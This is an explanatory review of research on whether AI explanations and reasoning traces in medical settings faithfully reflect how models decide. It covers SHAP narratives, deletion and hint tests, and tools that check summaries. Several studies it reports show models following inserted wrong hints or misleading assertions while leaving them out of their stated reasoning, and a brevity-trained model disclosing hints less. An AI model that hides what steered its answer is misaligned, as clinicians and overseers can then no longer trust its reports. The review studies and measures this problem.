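The final scores are probably somewhat too high. The same model writes, extracts and revises, and He and Martens report the same score that guides the revisions. The model can raise that score by making the text easier to extract, for instance by replacing "slightly improved their odds" with "the second most impactful factor". Such changes may also help human readers, but they mean the score is no longer an independent test. The researchers checked only the flagged narratives by hand, so the figures don't include errors that the extractor missed.

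They also count a blank value as correct, while the 2024 formula leaves it out. If a summary gives the right age, the wrong lactate and no number for urea, value agreement is 1/2 under the 2024 formula and 2/3 under theirs. Value scores from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

Vague wording limits what the loop can achieve. After up to nine revisions, 27 narratives from the study's five language models were still flagged, and the researchers judged that the extractor was mistaken in 23 of them. Typically the text described several inputs as "slight", "minor" or "marginal", which made it hard to tell which ranked highest. Having five extractors vote reduced such mistakes for most models, but all five were wrong in four of the 18 cases that remained with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

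The choice of extractor matters more when a summary lists more inputs. When He and Martens used narratives with eight inputs instead of four, rank agreement for the same 100 texts ranged from 66% to 78%, depending on the extractor. Developers who report such a score should also name the extractor they used.

### Plausible falsehoods and inputs the model never used

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, a November study, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) applied the check to unfavourable decisions about credit, employment and education, using 100 cases from each of four data sets. The models that wrote the narratives received the top three SHAP rows and the person's profile. The extractor came from a company that had made none of these models, and it was fully correct on 94 of the 100 narratives the researchers checked by hand.

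All five writers got at least 92% of values right overall, but some often got the sign wrong, meaning whether a factor counted for or against the person. Sign agreement was 99% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 94% for GPT-4.1, but only 76% for Ministral 14B and 71% for GPT-4o mini. In 86% of the sign errors, the text presented a factor in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. The two small models made this error with more than half of all favourable factors, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 3%. The researchers use the term "plausible falsehood" for a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP table.

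Hospitals have particular reason to worry about small models because they can run these models on their own computers, which keeps patient data on site.

Some errors appeared when no factor in the table supported the decision. In a third of the student cases, the top three factors all pointed towards passing, although the model had placed the student above its threshold for remedial classes. In such cases, Ministral 14B and Mistral Large described favourable factors as risks and wrote to students who had never failed a class about their past difficulties. The same problem could arise in a clinical summary if a patient's high risk comes from many inputs with small effects, while the three inputs with the largest effects all lower it.

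These errors affected some groups more than others. In the employment data, one to five years of experience counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed the sign in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so this error was enough to produce a gap between the sexes, even if the model had no information about anyone's sex. The direction of the most important factor was right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

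The risk models' inputs excluded protected attributes such as sex, race, age and, in two of the data sets, health. The language models that wrote the narratives received these attributes in the profile, with a note that the risk model had not used them. Most rarely mentioned them, and outside the student data 45 of the 46 mentions were disclaimers that the attribute had played no part. But GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 28% of narratives about students in poor health, compared with 2% for those in good health, and nearly half of these mentions described health as affecting the outcome. When the researchers changed only the label from good health to bad, mentions rose from 2% to 44%. Leaving health out of the prompt removed nearly all of them.

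Health has no row in the SHAP table, so rank and sign agreement can't detect a false claim about its effect. The researchers found these claims because they separately recorded every input each text mentioned. A clinical writer that receives the whole chart for context could make the same mistake with any past diagnosis in it.

Even the honest disclaimers left less room to cover the inputs. In the law school data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added them for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants. Because of the 250-word limit, narratives with a disclaimer covered 11% of the inputs outside the top three, compared with 24% for those without. In a three-bullet summary, a disclaimer could easily take up one bullet.

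### Coverage and completeness in a heart failure system

Omissions need a score of their own. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, report two, for a system that predicts whether intensive care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. The risk model uses 18 clinical inputs and some information derived from the patient's diagnostic codes. A language model then writes an explanation from the SHAP values, the measurements, a set of reference thresholds and the patient's notes. One is coverage, calculated as before except that only "eligible" inputs count. The other is:

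completeness = required items with the name, value and direction all correct ÷ all required items

Coverage was 0.942, and completeness, which the researchers adapted from Zytek and colleagues, was 0.718. Coverage was higher because it counts any mention of an input, even with the wrong value or direction, and gives more weight to inputs with large SHAP values. Completeness requires all three details and weights every item equally.

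The scores can differ widely, as the patient with the high lactate illustrates. Suppose the five largest inputs are the required ones, with absolute SHAP values of 0.10, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03. The text omits oxygen saturation, the smallest, and wrongly describes urine output as raising the risk, but is otherwise correct. Coverage is 0.25 ÷ 0.28, or 89%, while completeness is 3/5, or 60%.

Coverage also depends on which inputs count as "eligible". The denominator leaves out any input with an absolute SHAP value below 0.01. It also leaves out the embedding features, 32 numbers that represent the patient's diagnostic codes by their position in a medical terminology. These have no names a clinician would recognise, so it is understandable not to discuss them individually in the text, but they do influence the prediction. The lactate patient's twelve small inputs add up to 0.11, an average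 of just over 0.009 each. If all twelve fell below the threshold, a text that named the other five would have a coverage of 100%, compared with 72% if the denominator included everything.

Both scores are averages over 30 runs, in which the system repeatedly explained one patient's intensive care stay from the same data. The confidence interval for coverage, 0.925 to 0.959, therefore measures variation between attempts at one case and can't show how well the system would do on other patients. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also scored each text against a slightly different, resampled set of SHAP values, although the system always wrote from the same set. A value close to zero could change sign between the two sets, so some of the apparent errors may come from the resampling rather than the writing.

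A smaller model that the researchers tried sometimes wrote that the patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two drugs that support the heart and circulation, when the data recorded neither. If those inputs were eligible, mentioning them would have raised the coverage score.

### What a comparison with the table misses

An extraction check covers only the rows the writer received, so it misses anything lost in choosing them. It also treats the SHAP values as correct. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, compared SHAP on a credit model with LIME, a method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it. The two methods agreed on eight of the ten most important inputs but only loosely on their order, with a rank correlation of 0.43 that was not statistically significant. Their system averages the two and passes the top four inputs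 to a small language model with tight instructions. In one audited case, the text reversed the direction of three of the four. An extraction check would catch those reversals, but it would give a score of 100% to text that copied the averaged order perfectly, even though the two methods disagree on that order.

Directions can also be wrong in the attribution itself, before it is summarized. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers altered each of 116 internal features of a language model and measured the effect. SHAP's importance scores correlated modestly with the size of the effect (between 0.26 and 0.28), but its signs had no detectable correlation with the direction. Those figures don't carry over to a table of blood results, but finding such errors in a clinical model would take the same kind of test.

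Causal wording also passes the automated check. The sample explanation in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' paper attributes the patient's low oxygen to pulmonary edema ("likely due to pulmonary edema") and recommends more respiratory support. The patient's notes may support that diagnosis, but the SHAP values don't. "Low oxygen saturation raises the predicted risk" and "fluid on the lungs is lowering the oxygen and putting this patient's life in danger" would both count as correct, because both reduce to the same input with the same sign. The extractor can record the added cause as an assumption, but someone would then have to check it against the notes.

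## Perturbation experiments on the original medical reasoning

A summary can't be more accurate about the model than the trace it condenses, and reading the trace closely won't show how accurate the trace is. Researchers therefore change something, run the model again and see whether the answer changes.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, divide the faithfulness of a trace into three properties, which make it easier to see what each experiment tests. With P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, they are:

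- **Sufficiency:** H(A | C) is low, meaning that someone who reads only the trace would have little doubt about the answer.
- **Completeness:** I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, meaning that once you have the trace, the prompt tells you almost nothing more about the answer.
- **Necessity:** A depends causally on C, meaning that changing the trace changes the answer.

In the earlier example, the referring doctor had typed "PE?" in the chart. The trace cited heart rate, oxygen and surgery, and it was probably sufficient because most readers would guess pulmonary embolism from it. It was not complete because it left out the doctor's note, which determined the answer. The only way to tell whether the trace was necessary is to edit it.

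### Removing the evidence that a step cites

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested three closed models from 2025: ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Their deletion test works as follows:

1. The model answers a question and gives up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question.
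2. The researchers replace one quoted phrase in the question with the word "redacted".
3. The model answers the altered question from scratch.
4. If the answer changes, the step counts as causal. The researchers then restore the phrase and repeat the test with the next one.

Only 10% to 12% of reasoning steps counted as causal, which the researchers interpret as a sign that models often generate the justification after the answer is already determined.

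However, the test removes a finding from the question and has the model reason afresh, rather than editing the original reasoning. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, describes the test as redacting reasoning steps, which makes it sound like a direct test of whether those steps are necessary.

In one question, a six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and large vacuoles in his white blood cells, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. The model's first step quotes "recurrent bacterial infections". With that phrase redacted, the next sentence of the question still mentions several hospital stays for bacterial infections, and the hair and blood cells still point to the same disease, so a good paediatrician wouldn't change the diagnosis either. When a case contains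 overlapping clues, even an explanation that accurately describes the model's reasoning will score badly.

Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals rescued wrong answers more often than they damaged right ones. For ChatGPT-5 the rescue rate was 31% and the damage rate 5%. But the first figure is a share of the steps for the eight questions it initially got wrong, and the second is a share of those for the 92 it got right. Converting both to answers per 100 questions reverses the conclusion:

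| Model | Right before removal | Lost | Gained | Right after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92 | about 4.6 | about 2.5 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86 | about 9.5 | about 2.0 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 | about 8.0 | about 2.4 | 84 |

Removing the cited evidence damaged more answers than it rescued for all three models, as expected if the evidence mattered at least a little. The paper's text gives Claude's fall in accuracy as one point, but its table gives eight, which fits the damage and rescue rates.

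### Accuracy, consistency and consensus

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on GPT-4o-mini and five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For each of 150 MedQA questions, the model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, usually five. The researchers deleted these concepts from the question one at a time and asked the model again after each deletion. On average, 23% of the deletions changed the answer.

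They then compared this score with three things that people often take as signs of reliability.

The first was accuracy. Deletions changed 21% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones. The second was consistency, measured by asking each question ten times. The more often a model repeated its answer, the lower its score tended to be (rank correlation −0.47). The third was consensus. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time on average, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 9%. Bolla and colleagues conclude that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then add plausible reasons.

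These results don't establish that, though it may be true. A correct answer usually rests on several clues that agree, so deleting one doesn't change it. An unstable answer may change after any edit to the question. The study's paraphrasing test supports this second explanation. GPT-4o-mini reworded each question three times while keeping the clinical details. For OpenBioLLM, the rewording changed 51% of answers, while deleting a cited concept changed 28%. The figures for GLM-4.7 were 30% and 28%, and for MiniMax 14% and 13%. The score doesn't subtract this instability. MedGemma, a medical model, scored 90% on the questions it answered least consistently, and guessing is a more likely cause than unusually faithful reasoning.

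When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists of concepts overlapped by only 3% to 14%, which also makes the low overlap between models less striking.

Even so, a hospital that chooses a model because it is accurate, gives consistent answers and agrees with other models cannot tell from those qualities whether the model's explanations are faithful.

### Corrupting the reasoning itself

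In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, mostly small open ones, on four sets of medical questions by editing the reasoning traces directly. They removed the final answer from a trace, then cut the trace short, deleted a step, replaced a decisive word, added filler or swapped neighbouring steps. The model then continued from the edited trace and gave an answer.

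Accuracy hardly changed on average, and for 11 of the 14 models it changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. Among the nine open models not specially trained to reason, asking for only an answer worked about as well as asking for a reasoning trace, with a median difference of 0.4 points in favour of no reasoning.

This is better evidence about necessity than the deletion test, but the model still has the question while it continues, so it can rebuild whatever the researchers removed. The result therefore shows only that the model didn't need that particular text, not that reasoning played no part.

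A finer version of the truncation test measures probabilities. *LIFT* (2025) gives the formula for step i:

effect = log p(answer | question, whole trace) − log p(answer | question, steps before i)

Suppose a model gives pulmonary embolism a probability of 90% after the whole trace. If the probability was already 88% before step 3, the effect is log(0.90 ÷ 0.88), or about 0.02, so everything from step 3 onwards made almost no difference. If the probability before step 3 was 30%, the effect is about 1.1. A small effect means only that the probability was already close to its final value before step 3, and steps 1 and 2 may have brought it there.

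Xu and colleagues also edited the questions. In one, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness". Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and recommended the same drug. Other edits changed the patient's age or sex, or reversed a finding such as "reports fever". In 73% of cases, the trace didn't mention the change and the answer stayed the same.

The unchanged answer is often acceptable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and in 98.5% of them the original answer remained defensible. The missing change is more worrying, because a doctor who reads such a trace may be reading about a slightly different patient, and so will anyone who reads its summary. (A model could take in the new detail without writing it down, which this test would miss.)

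Traces can still have a strong effect on answers. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into a model's trace that discouraged it from listing an item it would normally include. DeepSeek-R1 then included the item roughly 10% to 40% of the time, down from almost every time. The questions were not medical, but the result makes it hard to argue that traces have no effect on answers. Models may be able to answer a typical exam question without relying on the trace.

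A trace with a bigger effect on the answer is not necessarily more honest. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B's traces disclosed the hint's influence in 89% of cases, compared with 54% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, yet hiding the trace shifted Qwen's answer probabilities less.

### Moving the correct option

Afolabi and colleagues' second test checks whether the position of earlier correct answers sways the model. They first show it three solved questions in which the correct answer is always option B, then a new question with the correct answer in a different position. A model that has picked up the pattern will tend to choose B, and an honest explanation would mention the pattern's influence.

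The pattern had almost no effect. The models wrongly chose B in only 1% to 2% of cases. No explanation mentioned position, but this isn't evidence of concealment, because position hardly influenced the answers. If anything, Gemini seemed to avoid B, since its accuracy was 80% when B was the right answer and 97% when another option was.

Other models are more sensitive to the order of the answer options. GPT-4o-mini's score fell by 39 percentage points when Xu and colleagues shuffled them. A position test therefore needs to be repeated for each model, and it provides evidence about honesty only when position changes the model's answers.

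### Inserting a hint

The hint test is the most direct check of completeness, because the researchers know what they added and can look for it in the explanation. Afolabi and colleagues appended a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each question, asked for two to four sentences of reasoning and searched them for phrases that credited the hint. These are the results when the hint was wrong:

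| Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude was the most open about the hints, but it followed wrong ones about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned them. It never mentioned correct hints.

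A model that follows instructions may reasonably use a hint in the prompt, but an explanation that attributes the answer to clinical findings alone is harder to defend. The search for set phrases could have missed subtle admissions, but probably not enough to explain both results of zero.

The explanations in this test were a few sentences written on request, so they resemble a short summary more than a full trace. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) used 8,627 medical questions to test two kinds of misleading context separately. One was a bare assertion that a wrong option was correct, and the other was an invented clinical claim that supported the wrong option. The bare assertion was more effective. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 49% of the time after the assertion and 21% after the invented claim. For gpt-oss-120b,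 an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 62% and 43%.

An assertion attributed to an authority raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 points, while one attributed to the patient raised it by only 4. A guess typed by a referring doctor would presumably have an effect closer to the authority's.

On a subset of 1,153 questions, the researchers checked where the models mentioned what they had been told. The trace of gpt-oss-120b omitted this information in only 2% to 6% of cases, but its visible response omitted the bare assertion in 93%. GPT-5.4, whose trace is hidden, left the assertion out of 87% of responses. Most of the responses that left it out had still followed it. Young (2026) found a similar pattern outside medicine in *Lie to Me*, where 12 open-weight models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their thinking text but only 28.6% of their answer text.

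So a developer who summarises the visible response may already have lost the most important warning, even if the trace contained it.

Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces in which a small model, R1-14B, reached the suggested wrong answer without mentioning the suggestion. They cut each trace at regular points, attached the first part to the same question without the suggestion, and had the model finish it 30 times. Any pull towards the wrong answer then had to come from the trace. The wrong answer typically reached 50% probability about a third of the way through when the suggestion had included invented evidence, and nearly three-quarters of the way through when it had been a bare assertion. The researchers did not compare these with uninfluenced traces, so the late rise might partly reflect how models normally settle on an answer. But the test does show that a suggestion can bias a whole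 line of argument without appearing in it.

### Physician and lay ratings

Afolabi and colleagues also asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate the three models' answers to 30 health questions from a public forum. The raters saw the question and the answers, but not which model had written them. On a scale of 1 to 5, the mean scores included:

| Model | Accuracy (physicians) | Completeness (physicians) | Potential harm (physicians, lower is better) | Ease of understanding (lay people) |
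|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 1.69 | 3.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.65 | 3.24 | 2.03 | 4.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.49 | 2.98 | 2.04 | 4.20 |

Lay people found the least complete answers the easiest to understand, which is a familiar risk with summaries. Physicians gave all three models almost the same score for logical consistency, between 4.02 and 4.10. Agreement among the raters was only moderate.

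These ratings measure whether an explanation is medically sound, not whether it is faithful. The raters never saw the hinted questions, so the study doesn't show whether a physician would have noticed anything wrong with the explanations for those questions.

### Diagnoses that lose a qualifier

A diagnosis reached in the trace can also be missing from the answer. In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) tested a maternal and child health model, adapted from Google's Gemma 4 31B, on 434 cases. The model's first attempt, limited to 3,000 tokens, produced no usable answer in 94 cases. In 75 of those 94 traces, text rules found a diagnosis that the model had explicitly settled on. When the software asked it to finish, the model gave the same diagnosis in 67 of the 75 cases. An earlier version of the model did so in 58 of 75.

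Changes between the trace and the final answer could help or hurt. In one case, the trace had settled on juvenile arthritis, but the final answer was osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, which the automatic grader marked correct. In another, the trace gave "postpartum hemorrhage due to coagulopathy", but the final answer was only postpartum haemorrhage, and the grader rejected it. Coagulopathy means the blood isn't clotting properly, so leaving it out could change the treatment. The paper doesn't report how often this kind of loss occurs.

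Taking the diagnosis from an earlier point in the trace also lowers accuracy. The cases come in pairs of similar patients with different diagnoses. The model got both patients right in 129 of 217 pairs when the last diagnosis in each unfinished trace replaced the missing answer. This fell to 122 when the model was stopped as soon as it had chosen the same diagnosis twice, and rose to 138 when it was allowed to finish. A summariser that picks out the first firm diagnosis in a trace could make the same mistake.

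Adewuyi and colleagues read saved traces without changing them. Their results show that a diagnosis was present before the final answer, but not that the reasoning around it produced the diagnosis.

### Training a model to reason briefly

Developers can also shorten the trace by training the model to write less. According to a 2026 news digest, researchers did this with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, two general-purpose open models. Afterwards, the models mentioned hints 7 to 35 percentage points less often, but the hints influenced their answers almost as much as before.

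Suppose a hint steers 100 answers and the original model discloses this in 80 of them. If the disclosure rate falls by 35 percentage points, the model discloses the hint in 45, and the number of answers steered without disclosure rises from 20 to 55. A plausible reason for the fall is that training for brevity favours words that help the model reach an answer, and disclosing a hint doesn't help.

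OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* also reports that models are easier to monitor when they think for longer. Two of the medical models in Xu and colleagues' study wrote traces of about 21 words, compared with about 160 for the group as a whole. One model neither mentioned the edited detail nor changed its answer in 89% of cases, and the other did neither in 96%, partly because their traces were so short. A hospital that wants short explanations is probably better off with a model that reasons at length and a separate summary, as long as the hospital keeps the full trace.

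### Do harder questions make traces more reliable?

Defenders of traces reply that most of these tests are too easy. A model can follow "the answer is B" without writing anything down. If a task is too hard to do without intermediate steps, the model has to write them where a reader can see them. They argue that a trace can therefore be useful even if it is incomplete, because it is most likely to include the work that most needs checking.

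Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025 with experiments on Google's Gemini models. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated the central test on 11 models from six families. The simple hints gave the answer away, while the complex ones required a calculation. For example, a complex hint might give the answer as the letter numbered (X + D) mod 4, where A = 0, B = 1 and so on. If X is 23 and D is 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to C.

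With simple hints, every model silently followed the hint more often than expected by chance, by 3 to 38 percentage points. With complex hints, the largest excess was 5 points, and models that used the hint generally wrote out the calculation. Dhoot notes that some models may have failed to decode the hint or not tried, so the result doesn't show that difficulty makes a model more honest.

The argument only partly applies to medicine. A referring doctor's guess, a diagnosis copied from an old note and a patient's own theory are all simple hints. The exam questions in these studies also seem to need little written reasoning, since Xu and colleagues' models did about as well without it. Calculating a drug dose from weight and kidney function, or reconciling ten years of conflicting records, should require a model to write out more of its reasoning. None of these medical studies tested such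 tasks.

Evidence on the effect of difficulty is mixed. Bolla and colleagues found that deleting a cited concept changed answers more often on hard questions, but they had only 23 hard questions, and unstable guessing could produce the same pattern. By contrast, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that harder tasks were consistently less monitorable. Which tasks count as hard also changes as models improve. In Dhoot's study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply large numbers without writing any steps, but most of the other models could not.

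Linzmayer and Elhadad provide the best medical support for the reply. They had a weaker model look for answers that had been steered by something other than the clinical evidence. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean answers, it caught 78% of the steered ones when it read the trace of gpt-oss-120b, and 23% when it read only the response. The 78% is probably an overestimate, because the researchers had given the weaker model a description of typical warning signs developed on the same data. Without that description, it caught 46% from the trace, still far more than from the response. A hospital could therefore show clinicians three bullets and have software read the whole trace in the background, if the model's supplier makes the trace available.

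## Comparing summaries with the reasoning they condense

Software can compare a summary with a SHAP table row by row. But a reasoning trace is continuous prose, so comparing it with a summary requires first splitting at least one of the two texts into separate items. The methods differ mainly in which text they split and what they do with the items.

For the invented patient with breathlessness, the short summary kept three of the six important points in the trace, all favouring a pulmonary embolism: pleuritic pain, a high D-dimer and recent surgery. A useful check would show that the other three are missing: heart failure had not been excluded because there was no NT-proBNP result (point 4), kidney function was unknown (point 5), and confidence was only moderate (point 6).

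### Testing each claim for support

Claim-by-claim checking starts from the summary:

1. Split the summary into single claims, each of which could be true or false on its own.
2. For each claim, find the passages in the source most likely to bear on it.
3. Have a language model label the claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the total.

The breathlessness summary scores 3 out of 3. If the summariser had invented a swollen calf, the score would be 3 out of 4, and the checker would flag that claim. The missing kidney result can't lower the score, because the checker only looks up claims in the summary.

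A checker that reads a bullet as one claim has to pass or fail all of it, even if the source supports only the surgery in "Recent surgery and a swollen calf". *uMedSum* (Nagar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits sentences only where necessary. An inference model estimates how likely it is that the source implies a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. The software keeps sentences with clear support, deletes those that clearly lack it, and splits the uncertain ones into smaller facts, testing each again. It could then keep the surgery and delete the swollen calf. In the paper's example, a summary of a heart ultrasound ended with "No symptoms were reported". The software deleted that sentence because the original report contained nothing about symptoms.

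*VeriFact* (2025), one of two tools with published comparisons against clinicians, checks AI-written clinical text against the patient's electronic record. On AI-written summaries, its labels matched those of clinicians for 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single claims. Agreement was probably higher for sentences because their extra context helps the software find the right passage in the record. With only two labels, supported or not supported, agreement was about 79% for both sentences and claims.

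A hospital that uses such a tool to decide whether to show a bullet needs a yes-or-no answer, so the 79% is probably the more relevant figure. If errors were independent, the tool would agree with a clinician on all three bullets of a summary about half the time (0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.49).

The other tool, FairSumEval, comes from *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026). It extracts single facts from a discharge summary, tests each against earlier evidence in the record, and looks for each one in a second summary of the same stay. Five clinicians each compared one complete summary with the facts extracted from it. They rated the extraction 4.8 out of 5 on average, and nobody gave less than 4. Each clinician also took four facts and judged whether the evidence supported each one, for 20 judgements in all. Even perfect agreement on all 20 would leave a 95% confidence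 interval reaching down to 84%. The clinicians worked on different patients, so the study can't show how often they would agree with each other.

Both tools compare text with a patient's record. A reasoning trace is a harder source to check against because it contains ideas that the model later dropped. Early in the breathlessness trace, the model ranked heart failure as the most likely diagnosis. A bullet that read "heart failure is the most likely diagnosis" would closely match that sentence, even though the model later revised its conclusion. *VeriFact* has a similar problem with old notes, because an error that clinicians later corrected can remain in an earlier document and count as evidence. A checker for traces therefore needs to read the rest of the trace and establish whether the conclusion still stood at the end.

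### Counting the points that survive

To find omissions, the checker has to start from the trace. Someone lists its important points, and a person or a language model then looks for each one in the summary:

coverage = important points found in the summary ÷ important points in the trace

The breathlessness summary keeps 3 of 6, or 50%. The better version given earlier, which also had three bullets, keeps all six.

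The score depends on which points the list includes. The same poor summary would score 3 out of 3 if the list contained only the clinical findings that favour the diagnosis, but about 3% if it contained every statement in a 90-statement trace. The good version would not score much higher on that longer list. The count also treats all points as equal. A developer could instead give double weight to points that might change what the doctor does, such as the possible heart failure and the unknown kidney function, and the poor summary would then score 3 out of 8.

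A published measure comes close to this. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCaseReasoning*, turned published case reports into 14,489 diagnostic questions, each with the reasons that the reporting clinicians gave for their diagnosis. Their measure, Reasoning Recall, is the share of those reasons that also appear in a model's trace, averaged over cases:

recall for one case = clinicians' reasons found in the trace ÷ all the clinicians' reasons

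One patient developed psychosis after a liver transplant for Wilson disease, which causes copper to build up in the body. The clinicians diagnosed schizophrenia after ruling out three other explanations: a recurrence of Wilson disease, the transplant drug tacrolimus, and drug misuse or another illness. A small Llama model considered only the first explanation, scoring 1/3, and got the diagnosis wrong. After training on the clinicians' reasoning, it covered all three and gave the right answer.

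DeepSeek-R1 had the best score on the 897 test cases, at 64.2%. This figure is fairly generous because each model answered every case ten times, and the researchers scored a trace with a correct diagnosis whenever there was one. The missing reasons were mostly rival diagnoses, or findings that ruled out a common disease. In one case, a model diagnosed Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection. The clinicians had rejected it because the rash was salmon-coloured and got worse whenever the fever spiked, which fits adult-onset Still's disease, an inflammatory illness. If a model never considers such evidence, a summary of its reasoning can't preserve it.

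Reasoning Recall compares a model's reasoning trace with the reasons clinicians wrote. To measure the fidelity of a summary, it would have to compare the bullets with the important points of the model's own trace instead. If the clinicians' reasons remained the reference, a summariser could raise its score by adding a medically sensible reason that the model never considered, which would be a fabrication.

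The matching step should carry over fairly well. An AI judge decided whether each reason appeared in the trace, and a physician who checked 89 of these decisions agreed with 84. The list of points would need its own check, since even the lists a language model extracted from the case reports were imperfect. Physicians who reviewed 100 cases found the reasoning faithful to the report and clinically relevant in 93% of them.

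Wu and colleagues also found that longer traces had higher recall (a correlation of 0.79 across models). Longer summaries are likely to have higher recall too, so a developer comparing two summarisers should give both the same word limit.

Coverage can also guide repairs. After removing unsupported claims, Nagar and colleagues pick out key sentences from the source, measure how similar each is to the phrases in the summary, and insert those with no close match. In the ultrasound example, this restored the finding that the cardiac index, a measure of how much blood the heart pumps, was normal. They insert sentences last because a strict checker may delete something important along with an error. Doctors preferred the resulting summaries six times as often as those from an earlier GPT-4 method in difficult cases, and equally often in straightforward ones. Inserting whole sentences makes the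 summary longer, though, so under a three-bullet limit the software would have to cut something else.

### Predicting the answer from the bullets alone

In a sufficiency test, a second model receives the summary without the trace or the chart and predicts the original model's answer. The tester first removes the answer from the bullets, since a bullet such as "pulmonary embolism likely" would make the task trivial. Running the test without any bullets also helps, because it shows how often the second model guesses correctly from the patient's complaint alone.

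Suppose the second model answers "pulmonary embolism" in 6 of 20 runs when given only the information that a man is short of breath after a hip replacement, and in 19 of 20 when also given the three bullets. The summary passes easily, even though it omits the kidney result and the possibility of heart failure. These omissions probably help it pass, because nothing in the bullets counts against an embolism.

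Even a perfect second model would not solve this problem. The definition that Jia and colleagues use only requires the text to determine the answer, and one-sided text often does that better than balanced text.

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) uses a related test for training. One model writes a reasoning trace, the software cuts it short, and several other models continue from there to an answer. The training rewards the first model for reasoning that the others can follow. On four sets of reasoning problems, this improved accuracy and three measures of faithfulness, including how often the model acknowledged using a hint. The method suits puzzles, where anything that leads readers to the right answer is useful. But training a summariser only on whether readers reach the same diagnosis would do little to make it mention the kidneys.

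The test would work better if the tester instead asked the second model whether heart failure has been excluded, whether the kidney function is known, and how confident the original model was. The three bullets don't answer any of these questions. Asking "What should the doctor do next?" would work less well, because a capable model might recommend a kidney test from general knowledge, which would hide the omission.

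### Changing a fact and rerunning the model

A bullet that accurately reports a reason in the trace would pass all the tests so far, even if that reason had no effect on the model's answer. To detect this, the tester applies the perturbation approach described earlier to a single bullet, changing the fact it cites in the patient's chart and running the original model again. If the answer hardly changes, the explanation is weak evidence of how the model decided, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out for traces.

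To check the D-dimer bullet, the tester would change the result from high to normal and run the model repeatedly, because a single changed answer could be chance. Suppose the model diagnosed an embolism in 18 of 20 runs before the change and in 11 of 20 after it. The D-dimer mattered, and the bullet should stay in the summary. If the count stayed at 18, the pain and the surgery may have been enough for the diagnosis without the high D-dimer, as with the overlapping clues in the exam questions described earlier.

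The tester can also change facts that the bullets leave out. Adding a high NT-proBNP result to the chart might switch the diagnosis to heart failure, which would show that the missing result mattered more than anything in the summary. Adding a poor kidney result probably wouldn't change the diagnosis, but it might change the recommended scan, so the tester should record the model's advice as well as its diagnosis.

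This test doesn't need the trace, so it works when the trace is hidden, but it can't show what caused a failure. If a bullet cites a finding that made no difference to the model's answer, the summariser may have made up that reason, or it may have accurately reported one that was in the trace but didn't affect the answer.

### Linking bullets to their sources

Software can link each bullet to the sentence it came from and let the reader judge, instead of giving a score. The simplest way is to ask the summariser for citations. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) tested a prompt that has the model write the summary and list the source sentences behind each statement.

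However, a model's own citations can be poor. In *From Attribution to Abstention*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked two small models to cite their sources when summarising radiology reports and online consultations. On a scale where 100 means a perfect match with the correct source sentences, the citations scored between 29 and 42, not much better than random ones.

Their alternative, ClinTrace, uses attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that determine how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. For each word of the summary, the software averages these weights across the network and finds the source sentence with the largest total. It then links each summary sentence to the source sentences it found for enough of that sentence's words. The links scored between 88 and 97.

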